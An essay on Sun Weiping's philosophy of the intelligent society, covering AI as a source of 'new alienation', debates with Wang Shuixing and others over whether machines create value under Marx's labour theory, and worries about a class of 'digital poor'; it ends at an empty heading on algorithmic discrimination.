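# Sun Weiping on the intelligent society and AI value alignment

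## Who Sun Weiping is and what he means by an intelligent society

Sun Weiping (孙伟平) is a Chinese Marxist philosopher who works on the theory of value and, in recent years, on artificial intelligence. He argues that information technology and AI are turning industrial society into a new kind of society, which he calls the intelligent society (智能社会). In much of his recent writing, he asks what will happen to people in this society, especially those whose work machines can do.

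Chongqing University's speaker biography, *The 49th Red Rock Lecture Series* (2024), lists Sun Weiping as a distinguished professor at Shanghai University and a professor in the School of Marxism at the University of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. He was previously deputy director of the Academy's Institute of Philosophy and editor-in-chief of the journal *World Philosophy*. He is also vice-president of the Chinese Association for Dialectical Materialism and chairs a professional committee on the philosophy of value. The biography credits him with 15 monographs and more than 300 papers and articles, some of them translations, and lists his fields as axiology and the "philosophy of intelligence".

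Sun was probably working on AI by 2019, though exactly when he started is unclear. Sun (2024), *论作为新型技术社会形态的智能社会* ("On the Intelligent Society as a New Form of Technological Social Form"), acknowledges a major grant (19ZDA018) from the National Social Science Fund, whose grant numbers begin with the year of the award. He has also written on value in general, including an essay on value and time.

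### The philosophy of value

Axiology, or the philosophy of value (价值论), studies what value is, how it relates to fact and how people evaluate things. The field is young in China. Wu (2018), in *Chinese Philosophy of Value over the Past Four Decades*, traces it to reflection on the Cultural Revolution and to the needs of the reform period, and identifies the public debate about the standard of truth as its direct trigger.

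One of its standing problems comes from David Hume, who separated knowledge of facts from judgements of value, which left later philosophers asking whether values can be derived from facts. *“休谟问题”的价值困境及其当代解答* (Yang, Chen and Jiang, 2009) presents the Marxist answer that practice connects the two. A farmer, for example, has to know the soil and want something from it, and planting involves both.

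Li Deshun, another former deputy director of the Academy's Institute of Philosophy, built an influential system on this idea. His book *Value Theory* (2014) grew out of his 1986 doctoral thesis. In the preface, he argues that the conditions of the subject, not the object alone, determine what a thing is worth. Fire and flood, for example, are useful or harmful only because of the situation of the people who have to deal with them.

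Li distinguishes "subjectiveness", which concerns only what goes on in a person's mind, from "subjectivity", which belongs to a whole person living in a society. He holds that value depends on subjectivity, so it can differ from person to person and still be a matter of fact rather than of opinion. A patient who hates the taste of a drug may still benefit from it (the example is not Li's).

"Subject" (主体) is therefore a technical term in this tradition for one who acts, has needs and evaluates, rather than merely contemplating the world. The object is what the subject acts on.

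Chinese textbooks usually define value more narrowly, in terms of needs. Lu Pinyue (2017), in *再论马克思的“价值定义”与马克思主义价值哲学之重建*, quotes a 2013 textbook as saying that an object has value for a subject when it can satisfy the subject's needs, and that the more fully it satisfies them, the greater its value. Writers who define value this way usually cite a sentence in Marx's notes on a textbook by the German economist Adolph Wagner, which says that the general concept of value arises from people's relation to outside things that satisfy their needs. Lu objects that the sentence states Wagner's concept of value, which Marx was attacking. Lu credits this objection to Hao Xiaoguang, who made it in 1986, and sets out to prove it.

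Lu starts from Marx's purpose in the notes. Wagner had dismissed the theory of value in *Capital* as a theory of costs taken from David Ricardo, and therefore not a "general" theory of value. Wagner's own general theory conflated use-value, which is what a thing is good for, with value, which for Marx is the socially necessary human labour that a commodity contains. Lu argues that if Marx had accepted that general concept, he would have granted Wagner's whole criticism.

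The grammar of the passage supports the same reading. The famous sentence is the conclusion of a long conditional: if people come to think and speak of useful things as "satisfying" them, and if German usage lets one call this "endowing" the things with value, then the general concept of value comes from needs. Lu holds that Marx rejected both conditions. On this reading, Marx thought people begin by working on things, with and sometimes against other people, rather than by noting which things suit them. He also thought Wagner was exploiting a coincidence of German, which builds both *Gebrauchswert* (use-value) and *Tauschwert* (exchange-value) on the word *Wert*.

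Lu instead defines value as a relation between people, carried by useful things. A loaf of bread has "natural value" because it feeds someone. It also has "social value" because the baker's labour ties the buyer to the baker, and Lu thinks this is the kind of value philosophy should study. Lu extends the idea from economics to ethics, law, politics and art.

Lu argues persuasively that the sentence is not Marx's definition of value, and quoting it as one is now hard to defend, but this matters less for the philosophy of value than Lu suggests. If Marx did not define value through needs, philosophers who do so can't cite his authority, but their definition might still be a good one, and Lu concedes that the textbook version is not entirely wrong. Lu also complains that the need-based concept dissolves society into isolated individuals. That seems fair to the textbook but much less fair to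 Li, who includes the subject's social existence in the concept from the start. They still disagree about whether value lies between a person and a thing, as Li holds, or between one person and another, as Lu holds.

Sun does not discuss the Wagner passage in the abstracts of his recent papers, so his position in this dispute can only be inferred. He writes about justice much as Li does. In the abstract of *Algorithmic Discrimination and Social Justice from the Perspective of Value Philosophy*, he wants to secure the status of all people as "value subjects". His writing on the economy, however, starts from Marx's labour theory of value. In the abstract of *劳动价值论的反思与新型价值论的构建* (2024), a paper on rebuilding that theory, he proposes developing it to account for mental labour, scientific knowledge and intelligent systems.

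Sun thus seems to use one concept of value for what matters to people and another for what commodities are worth, which is the separation that Lu deplores. Lu would also disagree with Sun's view that the activity of intelligent systems shares the general character of labour that creates value. For Lu, the value in a product is human life that labour has put into it, and a robot has no human life to put in.

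Sun also takes the term alienation (异化) from Marx. It is the condition in which what people make or do becomes a power over them, as when workers build machines that then set the pace of their work. Sun (2022) applies the idea to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Alienation of Human Beings*. In the paper's abstract, he describes AI as a "new external alien force".

### The intelligent society

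In the abstract of his 2024 paper on the subject, Sun defines the intelligent society as what results when people apply information technology and intelligent technology widely in the economy, politics, culture and social life, and a "paradigm of intelligentism" (智能主义范式) guides, changes and shapes society. He classes it as a "post-industrial" technological social form (技术社会形态), meaning a type of society identified by its leading technology.

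The definition has two parts, acquiring the technology and reorganising work around it, and the first can happen without the second. A ministry that scans its paper forms and then processes them exactly as before has only acquired the technology. Sun's talk of a paradigm suggests that he wants the reorganisation too, but he does not spell out in the abstract what intelligentism consists of, which leaves the more interesting part of the definition rather open.

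Sun gives the new society four basic features, which he says mark it off from fishing and hunting society, agricultural society and industrial society. He lists them without explanation, so the glosses below are only the ordinary sense of the words:

- Digitalisation: people record and handle more and more of the world as data.
- Virtualisation: some of what people do, such as trading or attending a class, moves onto networks and no longer needs a physical place.
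- Intelligence (智能化, literally "becoming intelligent"): machines take over some perceiving and judging, where industrial machines mostly replaced muscle.
- Human-machine cooperation or integration: people and machines carry out tasks jointly, perhaps so closely that one can no longer tell their contributions apart.

The "or" in the last item matters because cooperation and integration are different relationships. In cooperation, human and machine remain two parties, and one can still ask which is in charge. Integration makes it less clear which is in charge and who the subject is. The Chinese includes both terms, but the English abstract has only "human-machine integration".

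It is also unclear how new this society is. Sun says that futurists and other thinkers have already described it, under names such as "post-industrial society", "information society" and "network society". Some of these names were in use by the 1970s, long before machines could hold a conversation. If they all describe the same thing, then digitalisation and virtualisation must be the main defining features, and the intelligent society is several decades old. If AI makes the decisive difference, then the other two features matter more, and the older writers were describing something else.

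In *技术驱动的社会转型与中国特色社会学学科发展* (2024), an account of the same change, the sociologist Shi Ying avoids the difficulty by treating the intelligent society as the advanced stage of the information society. Shi also writes that productivity grows by addition in agricultural society, by multiplication in industrial society and exponentially in intelligent society, though this is more a vivid slogan than a measurement.

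### Technology and ownership

Orthodox Marxism classifies societies by who owns the means of production, as primitive communal, slave, feudal, capitalist or communist, with socialism as the early stage of communism. Technological social forms are a different classification, and societies with the same form can have different systems of ownership. In 1960, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union were both industrial societies but had opposite systems of ownership.

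Which list one prefers depends on what one thinks drives history, as the book chapter *迈向智能社会* ("Towards the Intelligent Society") observes of all such schemes. Some Chinese Marxists use both lists. *人类智能文明新形态* ("A New Form of Human Intelligent Civilization") distinguishes capitalist from socialist intelligent civilisation, and says that the capitalist form has a head start but expects the socialist form to have more room to grow. Others give priority to the mode of material production. Wang Shuixing argues in *The Internal Logic of Intelligent Society, a Community with a Shared Future* that it determines the overall character of a society, and insists on distinguishing AI itself from its application.

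In the abstract of the 2024 paper, Sun mentions neither ownership nor communism, but he has not dropped Marx's framework. According to Marxism Research Network's *2025 Development Report on Philosophical Research*, he holds that to resolve the "basic social contradictions" of the intelligent era, people must turn them into a force for development. Marxists normally use that phrase for the conflict between a society's productive forces and its relations of production, which include ownership. So he probably means the technological classification to supplement Marx's. Even so, calling a society "intelligent" does not specify who owns the machines, which matters greatly to a Marxist. If AI harms workers, no one can tell from the label whether to blame the technology or its owners.

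### A hard case

Suppose that a country has factories which run almost without workers, while its teachers still use blackboards and its officials still keep paper files. Is it an intelligent society? (The case is not Sun's.)

By the wording of Sun's definition, this country is not an intelligent society, because the technology has to spread through politics, culture and social life as well as the economy. But a technological social form is supposed to take its name from the leading technology, and intelligent technology clearly leads production here. Britain in 1850 counts as industrial even though its Parliament did not depend on steam power. The paradigm of intelligentism might settle the question if we could ask whether the schools and ministries had begun to reorganise themselves around the automated economy, but we would need to know what the paradigm requires.

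China is a milder case. Shi describes the country as going through two overlapping and uneven transitions, from agricultural to industrial society and from industrial to intelligent society. Li Youmei, in *数字时代多社会形态叠加与新公共性的再思索*, goes further, arguing that several social forms exist side by side in China today. Both sociologists in effect drop the assumption that a country has only one social form at a time. Wei Xu (2025), in *面向智能社会的中国式现代化价值取向*, also calls the intelligent society a technological social form, but treats it as a distant prospect of modernisation.

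Sun could give the same answer. The Chinese names of his features mostly end in 化, the equivalent of "-isation", and so describe processes that can go further in one place than in another. On that reading, the imaginary country is an intelligent society in its factories and an industrial one in its classrooms. This is sensible, but it makes his concept better for describing the direction of change than for classifying countries. Sun calls the arrival of the intelligent society an epoch-making change, and without some threshold nobody can check whether a given country has undergone it.

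Sun is less concerned with sorting countries than with what the change means for people. In his papers on alienation, the labour theory of value and algorithms, and in the lecture that Chongqing University's *"Labor" of Intelligent Systems and Its Social Consequences* (2024) reports, he raises these questions of value:

- whether people are becoming the servants of a technical system that they built themselves;
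- whether intelligent systems perform labour, and whether that labour creates value;
- what happens to ordinary workers when automation makes them unnecessary, and what rights labour should have;
- how to keep algorithms from discriminating and build justice into them, which is one case of value alignment (making an AI system's goals and behaviour agree with human values);
- what kind of education, and what kind of person, the new society needs;
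- how human beings and machines can live and work together.

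## The argument that artificial intelligence alienates people in a new way

Sun first made this argument in Chinese in 2020, in the paper 人工智能与人的“新异化”, published in *Social Sciences in China* (中国社会科学). The English version, *Artificial Intelligence and the New Alienation of Human Beings*, appeared in 2022. He holds that AI is a human product that has begun to rule the people who made it. In the English abstract, he describes three aspects of this "new alienation" (新异化). Intelligent technology dominates people because the whole of society runs on it. It also takes over their work, so that those he calls the digital poor (数字穷人) drop out of the economy. Intelligent robots blur the line between human and machine, which leaves people unsure what they themselves are.

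### The domination argument

The core argument concerns domination, and it has four steps:

1. People make AI.
2. AI becomes the basic technical support of the whole society.
3. People who live in that society have to live by the demands of its technical support.
4. So something that people made now rules them.

Sun does not state the third step in the abstract, but the conclusion does not follow without it. The fourth step is the definition of alienation, which Sun shares with Marx. He therefore claims that people are becoming the "vassals" and "slaves" of a high-speed intelligent social system.

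The third step is too weak to justify such strong words. A city depends on its sewers and has to respect what they can carry, but its residents are not vassals of the sewers (the example is not Sun's). Dependence becomes domination only when a system also makes decisions about particular people that they cannot refuse or change without undue hardship.

Sun (2022) partly fills this gap in a paper on consumption, *论数字资本主义时代的消费异化* ("On the Alienation of Consumption in the Age of Digital Capitalism"). He points out that platforms ask people to agree to the collection of their data but shut out anyone who refuses. People who stay offline end up on the margins of society, but going online exposes them to manipulation. The system analyses users' data and recommends products, until it seems to identify their needs better than they can themselves. Sun's abstract mentions both "overt" and "covert"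 domination. The terms of service would be a natural example of the first, and the recommendations of the second.

The terms of service are a much better example than the product recommendations, because a person who cannot refuse them is plainly under somebody's power, while a buyer may simply have wanted the recommended product. Sun also writes that reliance on technology is making people forgetful and stupid, and that some no longer know how to work or live when a device fails. He cites no evidence for these claims, which badly need it.

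### Comparison with the factory

Marx found four kinds of alienation in work under capitalism. Workers lose control of what they make and of the activity of making it. They also become estranged from their "species-being", the free and conscious activity that makes them human, and from one another. In *数字技术资本化与劳动新异化* ("The Capitalisation of Digital Technology and the New Alienation of Labour"), Xiao Feng (2022), a colleague of Sun's at Shanghai University, quotes Marx's point that the conditions of labour use the worker, instead of the worker using them, and that machines turn this inversion into a technical fact.

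Technical systems that rule the people who operate them are not new, but Sun thinks they now reach further. In the consumption paper, he traces alienation beyond production into shopping, friendship and politics. He also thinks this alienation is harder to see. Marx's workers knew who owned the factory, felt miserable at work and felt at ease only when they were not working, whereas Sun thinks digital consumers feel at ease only while consuming and feel lost when they have left their phones at home.

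Xiao describes a similar change in work. Factory workers worked because they had to, and a human overseer watched them during fixed hours. Monitoring software now tracks employees at home as well, and many office workers volunteer for longer hours because they fear that machines will otherwise make them redundant. Xiao calls this "actively forced labour" (主动性受迫劳动).

If people no longer notice their alienation, it is hard to say what would count as evidence of it. Sun seems to take misery at work as a sign that workers are alienated, and contentment online as a sign that consumers are even more so. He would do better to ask whether people can leave a platform, find out why it treated them as it did, and get a decision changed. These are facts about power, which his definition is about, and they do not depend on how people feel.

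One may also doubt that this alienation is entirely new. Hu Daping and Wang Xiaochun (2026), in *社会生产的自动化及其后果* ("The Automation of Social Production and Its Consequences"), also expect a technical structure that runs independently of human intervention, but they regard it as one more stage in the automation that began with the Industrial Revolution. They seem right about the domination strand of the argument. The relation between people and their product is the one Marx described, and AI extends it to more people and more of their lives.

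### The blurred line between human and machine

The third strand is more plausibly new, because AI imitates the mind, whereas factory machines imitated limbs. Sun writes in the 2022 abstract that intelligent robots have strongly affected human nature and people's position as conscious agents, and have made "What is man?" a prominent question of our time.

It is not obvious why this counts as alienation. By Sun's definition, a product must become a power over its makers, and a robot that merely resembles people has no power over anyone. He may have in mind something closer to Marx's idea of the loss of species-being. If people have always understood themselves as the beings who think and work, and machines come to do both, people can no longer understand themselves that way, even if the machines are perfectly obedient.

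In the consumption paper, Sun argues that people who let algorithms choose for them lose the ability to choose for themselves, which also unsettles the idea of what a human being is. The line between humans and machines can therefore blur because people become less capable, as well as because machines become more capable. This loss of human ability connects this strand to the first, since people who have stopped using their judgement are easier to rule.

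Han Shuifa (2019), a philosopher at Peking University, is more optimistic about the same changes in *人工智能时代的人文主义* ("Humanism in the Age of Artificial Intelligence"). Han finds the popular attitude contradictory, because people deny that human nature has to change and yet despair at what AI may become. Han thinks people increase their own intellectual powers as they build and improve AI, and that from now on they must deliberately promote their own evolution. Both philosophers could be right, because building a recommendation system probably does make an engineer cleverer but does little to help the shopper who follows its recommendations.

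### Sun's remedies

Sun's remedies in the 2022 abstract include new theories of alienation for the intelligent era, action to build an ideal society and the evolution of human beings themselves. He also wants an "ecological system" in which people and intelligent machines evolve and grow together. He shares Marx's goal of free people who can develop all their abilities.

These are aims more than measures. "Evolution" might mean either better education or implants and edited genes, which would call for very different policies. Joint evolution is also hard to reconcile with the third strand. If the blurring of the line between humans and machines is part of the problem, growing closer to machines could make it worse, unless the two develop side by side as distinct partners.

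Sun makes more definite proposals in the consumption paper. He proposes joint ownership of digital technology and data, with a central database backed by the state. Individuals would hold shares in data capital, and a data tax on digital companies would return part of the profit to the people whose data they use. He would also make algorithms transparent, have their development reviewed ethically and hold someone responsible for malicious ones. He recommends lifelong learning to consumers, which suggests that he means "evolution" in the milder sense.

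### Wang Shuixing's reply

Wang Shuixing (2022), a professor of Marxism at Jiangxi Normal University, explicitly rejects the idea of a "new alienation" in *人工智能与马克思人的本质的“新确证”*. The reply appeared in *Marxism Studies* (马克思主义研究) one issue after Sun's paper on consumption, but Wang cites only Sun's 2020 paper.

Wang argues that AI is a "new confirmation" (新确证) of human nature. In this tradition, people confirm their powers by making things that display them, as a bridge displays its engineers' skill. Marx located the human essence in human beings themselves, in labour and in social relations, and Wang says AI enriches all three. Implants and networks extend people's bodies and minds. Machines take over dull and heavy work and leave people the work that needs intuition, feeling and imagination. Even a smartphone greatly widens its owner's relations with the world.

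Wang sees the blurred line much as Sun does, but welcomes it. Wang accepts that the thoughts and decisions of a person with an implanted chip and a cloud connection would no longer be that person's alone, and thinks this enlarges human nature. That conclusion is rather hasty, because a chip controlled by an employer would extend the employer's powers as well as the worker's.

Wang first classes the new alienation with "doomsday" theories about the singularity and the end of humanity, but leaves it out when later dismissing such risks as counterfactual. Wang accepts that AI harms people under capitalism, arguing that capital uses it to make some workers superfluous and to exploit the rest less visibly. Where labour is in charge, Wang argues, the same machines give people time for science, art and education. Wang concludes that capital is what alienates people, and that socialist use of AI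 removes the cause.

Many Chinese Marxists take this view. Xiao quotes Marx on the need to distinguish machines from their capitalist use. Xiao had already argued in *从机器悖论到智能悖论* (2021) that only a change of system can resolve the contradictions of intelligent capitalism. Yuan Wei (2021), in *人工智能：统治人类还是服务人类？* ("Is Artificial Intelligence to Rule or Serve Human Beings?"), argues that the benefits and risks of AI both come from how it is used, which depends on the mode of production.

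Yuan's version is more consistent than Wang's. Wang credits the good effects to technology, whose progress also advances human nature, and blames the bad ones on capital. Marx wrote that the hand-mill gives you feudal society and the steam-mill capitalist society, and Wang adds that the "intelligent mill" will produce socialism and communism. But if the effects of a technology depend on who uses it, crediting AI with liberating people is as mistaken as blaming it for alienating them.

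In one sentence Wang calls the new alienation a mere "episode" (插曲) in the advance of history, with a footnote to Sun's 2020 paper. The footnote probably only shows where the term comes from, though a reader could easily take it to mean that Sun himself regards the alienation as passing. Sun does not say so in the abstract, where he warns of an "existing or imminent" risk and urges people to act. In the consumption paper, he writes that alienation will not leave the stage of history of its own accord. "Episode" is an odd word for Wang to choose, since Wang also grants that alienation will last through the whole transition to communism and that AI alone will not end it.

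### Technology or ownership

In the abstract of the alienation paper, Sun writes that AI itself "splits into its own opposites" and mentions neither capital nor private property, so a reader of the abstract alone would conclude that he blames the technology. In the consumption paper, he blames a "logic of capital" and a "logic of technology", which reinforce each other under private ownership. The logic of capital is the pursuit of profit, and the logic of technology is the tendency of technical systems to maximise efficiency and neglect places and people that are of no use to them. He says private ownership amplifies the autonomy of digital technology, which implies that the technology has some autonomy to begin with.

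Sun and Wang both want to abolish capitalist private ownership, but they differ over how much of the problem would remain afterwards. Sun proposes separate measures against the logic of technology, which would hardly be necessary if ownership were the whole cause. Wang also wants socialist governance to correct the bad effects of AI, but thinks only socialism and communism can remove alienation itself. Their main disagreement is over whether an AI system that belonged to everyone could still dominate the people who lived under it.

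A delivery rider who works for a private platform can serve as an example (it is neither Sun's nor Wang's). An algorithm assigns her orders, sets a deadline for each and cuts her pay when she is late. When riders cut corners to arrive on time, the system records faster trips and shortens the next deadline. The riders' own effort adds to the pressure on them, which makes this a clear case of alienation. Wang would attribute it to the company, which profits from every minute saved, and Sun would attribute it to the company and the algorithm together. Both explanations fit, so the example gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

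If the city bought the platform and kept the software, the profits would go to the public, but the deadlines would keep tightening and riders would still have nobody to argue with. This supports Sun's argument, because an algorithm that minimises delivery times will put pressure on riders whoever owns it. Friedrich Engels conceded something similar in his 1870s essay "On Authority", arguing that workers who took over a large factory would still have to follow the timetable set by its machinery.

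Wang's answer is that changing the legal owner is not enough, and that society as a whole must control the productive forces and plan their use. A city platform that pays by the delivery and competes for customers falls well short of this. The answer is fair, but if only a fully socialist society can test the theory, then no public enterprise that exists today could be evidence against it, however badly it treated its riders.

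Suppose finally that the riders on the public platform win the right to set the algorithm's targets, and vote for longer deadlines. Most of the domination disappears, although the technology is the same. This counts against the argument in Sun's abstract, taken alone, that AI dominates people because society runs on it. It does not prove Wang right either, because a strong union could win the same change from a private company. The domination depends most on who can set and change the system's goals.

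Ownership usually settles that question, but public owners can keep the power to themselves. Xiao, for instance, wants socialist societies to use digital monitoring to promote social harmony and improve governance, so the rider might still be monitored. Sun's central database carries a similar risk. The technology also matters, whoever owns it. The rider could at least shout at a human dispatcher, who could impose the same deadlines but could not time every rider at every junction.

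### The discussion since

Chinese writers still disagree about the cause. Wu Feiyan and Zheng Yiming (2025), in *人工智能时代人的多重异化问题探究*, a paper on "multiple alienation", stay close to Sun's three strands and add a fourth, in which online contact crowds out meetings in person, though Sun had already described this in his consumption paper. They also think a self-aware superintelligence might take alienation further. In the abstract they do not mention capital, and they ask people to understand their own position and find a way to live in harmony with machines, which would do little for the delivery rider unless someone also changed the algorithm's deadlines.

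Others side with Wang. *数字化生存世界对人类精神的异化及其本质澄明* (2025) examines what digital life does to the human spirit. Like Sun, it counts blunted feeling and weaker critical thought among the symptoms, but it traces them to capital, which appropriates people's mental labour without paying for it. As a remedy, it proposes combining socialist institutions with traditional culture. In *人工智能时代劳动解放的限度与效度*, Liu Weibing and Li Wenbo (2025) doubt that collaborative ways of working can break capital's control of technology, and they too look to Chinese socialism.

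In *基于马克思的“机器体系”叙事逻辑建构智能时代新型人机关系*, Wang Yaqi (2026) returns to Marx's account of the machine system, in which machines both raised productivity and served as tools of exploitation. Wang Yaqi therefore wants to guard against the risks of AI while building a new relationship with it, in which people and machines would form a unit, share their abilities and even empathise with each other. The mutual empathy is the hardest part to assess, because a person can truly empathise with a machine only if the machine feels something.

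## Machine labour, economic exclusion and algorithmic discrimination

Sun's account of alienation assumes that intelligent systems can do human work. He also thinks their work resembles the labour that gives commodities their value. This is a bold claim for a Marxist, because Marx's theory of exploitation depends on human labour being the only source of value.

### The labour theory of value

In the labour theory of value (劳动价值论), the value of a commodity depends only on the "socially necessary" labour time, which is the time that workers of average skill need to make it with the equipment normal in their trade. A slow carpenter's chair is therefore worth no more than the same chair made by a quick carpenter.

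Marx distinguishes living labour, which workers are doing now, from dead labour, which earlier workers put into the materials and machines. Only living labour adds new value, while dead labour passes its existing value on to the product. If a loom took 1,000 hours to build and wears out after weaving 10,000 metres of cloth, it transfers a tenth of an hour to each metre, and never more than 1,000 hours in total.

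Profit comes from the gap between the value workers add and the value of their wages. Suppose someone works for eight hours, and the goods her daily wage buys took four hours to make. Her employer keeps the value she adds in the other four hours, which Marx calls surplus value. She has worked those four hours without pay, even though her employer paid the full price for her ability to work.

### Sun's revision

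In the abstract of his 2024 paper on the theory, Sun argues that people now work mainly with their minds, and that mental labour has become the main source of the value of commodities. He adds that intelligent systems can take on some of the tasks and responsibilities of labour, and that their activity has the "general character" of labour that creates value, and he is open to constructing a new theory of value.

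Sun's claim about mental labour is fairly mild. Marx already treated an hour of skilled labour as worth several hours of simple labour, so his labour theory of value can cover engineers as well as weavers. Software is harder to fit into the theory because it costs almost nothing to copy. To take an example that is not Sun's, a program that took 10,000 hours to write and runs in a million factories passes on 36 seconds of labour to each, though it may save each factory thousands of hours. Cases like this may be part of why Sun wants the theory to take more account of scientific and technical knowledge.

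The claim that machine labour has the general character of value-creating labour is ambiguous. Sun probably means that intelligent systems really add value. The claim could also mean only that a robot, like a worker, turns materials into something useful, but nobody would dispute that, and it would hardly call for a new theory of value.

A furniture factory shows what would follow (the example and its numbers are not Sun's). Each batch of chairs contains 100 hours of labour. Materials and machines account for 60 of these, and the workers add the other 40. The workers' wages are worth 20 hours, so the factory makes a profit of 20 hours. Then the owner replaces all the workers with an intelligent system, which passes on 10 hours of its own value to each batch as it wears out.

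On the classical theory, the workers' 40 hours disappear and each batch now contains 70. While most competitors still employ workers, chairs sell at a price that reflects 100 hours, and the owner makes a profit of 30. Once everyone has automated, the price falls to 70 and the profit is gone. In *人工智能的马克思劳动价值论审思*, a paper on AI and the labour theory of value, Wang Shuixing (2021) quotes a passage of *Capital* in which Marx describes this fall in value and concludes that surplus value comes from the workers who operate the machines, never from those the machines replace.

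In Sun's revision, the system adds some value, but he does not explain in the paper's abstract how to measure it. One might credit the system with the 40 hours of work it replaced. Each batch would then contain 110 hours, more than when people made the chairs, although automation is supposed to make goods cheaper. One might instead count the hours the system runs, say 5 per batch, for a total of 75. That avoids the absurd result but doesn't explain why an hour of a machine's running should equal an hour of a person's work. Sun's revision needs a unit for the system's contribution before it can be considered a full theory.

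### What becomes of exploitation

Suppose the system does add 5 hours. The owner pays it no wage and so keeps all 5 as profit, even after every competitor has automated. Nobody in the factory has worked unpaid to produce this profit. If Sun is right, Marx's claim that profit comes from unpaid human labour is no longer true in general, though it may still hold wherever people do the work.

Sun could defend the claim by tracing the 5 hours back to the engineers who built the system and the people whose data trained it. But then the system itself has added nothing, and the revision is unnecessary. He could also say that the owner exploits the machine, but that makes sense only if a machine can be wronged.

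It would be simpler to give up the claim and say that the owner profits from owning something everybody needs. This fits Sun's proposals for joint ownership of data and a data tax rather well, but it changes the complaint against capitalism. Workers could no longer say that the owner had taken what they made, only that the owner's share is unfair, which a liberal could also say.

The classical theory has its own difficulty explaining profit when few workers remain. Marx thought that competition spreads surplus value across industries, so an automated factory can draw profit from the labour of workers elsewhere, but this is no longer possible when there are hardly any such workers. Zhao Min and Wang Jinqiu (2020), in *资本主义智能化生产的马克思主义政治经济学分析*, a study of intelligent production under capitalism, argue that automation is already eroding the production of value on which capitalism rests. They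 expect capital to respond by keeping production within narrow limits, which will hold back intelligent technology.

### Wang Shuixing's case against machine value

Wang holds in the 2021 paper that AI creates no value and that its "labour", which Wang always puts in quotation marks, is not equivalent to human labour. Wang openly says that admitting AI could completely replace human labour would mean denying the labour theory of value, and with it the foundations of classical Marxism. That gives a Marxist a reason to hope the theory is true, but it is not evidence for the theory.

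Wang mainly argues that AI depends on people throughout. Engineers design it, and people supply its goals and data. Even the "unmanned" factory needs engineers, who have only moved from the shop floor to the control room and the research centre. Wang concludes that any value AI seems to create comes from the workers who develop and use it. Wang applies the same reasoning to copyright. In January 2020 a court in Shenzhen ruled that an article generated by Tencent's software was a protected work. In Wang's view, the ruling confirms the rights of the program's owner but has no bearing on whether the program can create value.

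Wang also uses Marx's point that even the worst architect is better than the best bee in one respect, because the architect builds the cell in the mind before building it in wax. Wang argues that labour is purposeful, whereas AI collects data, builds models and completes the tasks people set.

But a hired bricklayer also carries out somebody else's plan, and Marx counts bricklaying as labour that creates value. So working towards another person's goal can't be what disqualifies the machine. Wang needs a deeper difference, perhaps that the bricklayer has purposes of her own and has agreed to set them aside for the day.

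Wang also argues that machines do not buy goods, so if they replaced workers on a large scale, nobody would be left to buy what they made. AI has kept spreading through industry without such a collapse in demand, and Wang infers that human labour must still be the source of value. This does not follow, since demand has held up because most people still have incomes, and that would be equally true if machines created value.

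Wang makes a better argument, though only in passing, that when people exchange commodities they are really exchanging their labour. If value is a relation between producers who trade, then a machine is not part of that relation, however clever it becomes, because it owns nothing and trades with nobody. Wang therefore says that AI changes how many useful things an hour of labour produces, but not how much value that hour creates.

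This is consistent, and I think it is the best defence of the classical view.

But it implies that a fully automated country could be very rich and produce almost no value, so the theory would explain little about where the country's wealth came from or who received it.

In the paper on labour liberation discussed earlier, Liu Weibing and Li Wenbo take a position between Wang's and Sun's. They agree with Wang that AI is dead labour and creates no surplus value. Marx thought dead labour needs living labour to set it to work, but they hold that AI can pass its value on to products without living labour. They therefore say AI is no longer "merely" dead labour, and so concede part of Sun's point.

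### The digital poor

The dispute about value bears on what may happen to workers. If only human labour creates value, capitalism can never do entirely without workers, and Wang concludes that they will not become a "useless class", a phrase that the historian Yuval Noah Harari made popular. If machines create value too, capitalism could in principle do without workers. Sun's revision gives his warning about the digital poor a theoretical basis, although he does not make this connection in his abstract.

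However, Wang's theory gives individual workers little reason to feel secure. The owner of the furniture factory compares costs and does not care where value comes from. Even if automation eventually destroyed everyone's profits, each owner would still have a reason to automate before the others.

Sun's argument about exclusion, which belongs to his wider account of the new alienation, can be set out in five steps:

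1. Intelligent systems become able to do more and more kinds of work.
2. Employers use them to replace people.
3. Many of those people find no other work.
4. People without work lose their income, and also the worth that work gives them.
5. So they drop out of the economy, and their lives become empty.

The third step distinguishes the digital poor from Marx's "reserve army" of the unemployed, which kept wages down and went back to the factories when trade improved. Employers will not need the digital poor even in the next boom.

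In *人工智能的文明作用及其发展悖论*, a paper on the paradoxes of AI's development, Liu Haijun (2021) also expects workers to become unemployed and useless under capitalism. Liu blames private ownership, which separates workers from the means of production and turns the time machines save into unemployment instead of leisure. Wang largely agrees about the cause but rejects the prediction, calling "absolute unemployment" counterfactual in the 2022 reply. In the 2021 paper, Wang nevertheless accepts that AI can take over writing, teaching and even judging, and that governments should prepare for technological unemployment.

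Researchers can now measure the first step with the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on real freelance projects and counts how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, though agents have improved greatly since then.

Employment figures from the same year give the third step little support. According to official statistics, American unemployment stayed between 4% and 5% throughout 2025, a low rate that would be hard to reconcile with a large class of people whom the economy no longer needs.

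These figures are not much evidence against Sun either, because agents that failed at nearly every project could hardly have replaced many people. Even much better agents might take a while to affect employment, because a job usually involves more than a series of separate projects, firms take time to reorganise, and somebody has to check the work of an agent that often makes mistakes. Unemployment statistics can also miss some of the damage, since a freelance illustrator who loses half her commissions still counts as employed, and someone who gives up looking for work does not count as unemployed. A large excluded class could therefore still emerge, but the figures for 2025 show no clear sign of one, at least in the United States.

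Exclusion might also take the form of insecure work, which Sun does not emphasise. In *How Will Artificial Intelligence Affect Our Work?*, the Peking University economist Zhang (2025) describes jobs as becoming "increasingly informal, fragmented, and task-oriented". People who live from one small task to the next are still part of the economy, but they have no secure place in it. Zhang also ranks Chinese occupations by their exposure to language models, though an exposed occupation may gain a useful tool rather than lose its workers.

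The fourth step combines the loss of income with the loss of worth, which need different remedies. A government can replace lost income with a payment, but it can't restore worth that way. Losing paid work does not always make life empty, however. Many pensioners live full lives, partly because nobody thinks less of them for not having a job. How much the digital poor suffer will therefore depend on whether other people continue to judge them by whether they have a job.

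Wang Tianen (2024), another philosopher at Shanghai University, is more hopeful in *马恩劳动理论的信息科技展开*, a paper on Marx and Engels's theory of labour. Marx and Engels wrote of abolishing labour but also described it as humanity's primary need. Wang Tianen reconciles the two by arguing that only repetitive labour, which deprives activity of meaning, should be abolished, and that AI takes this over and leaves people with creative work. But freelance projects are often creative, and AI agents are getting better at those too. People may still want to write or design for its own sake, but they will need another source of income.

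### Algorithmic discrimination

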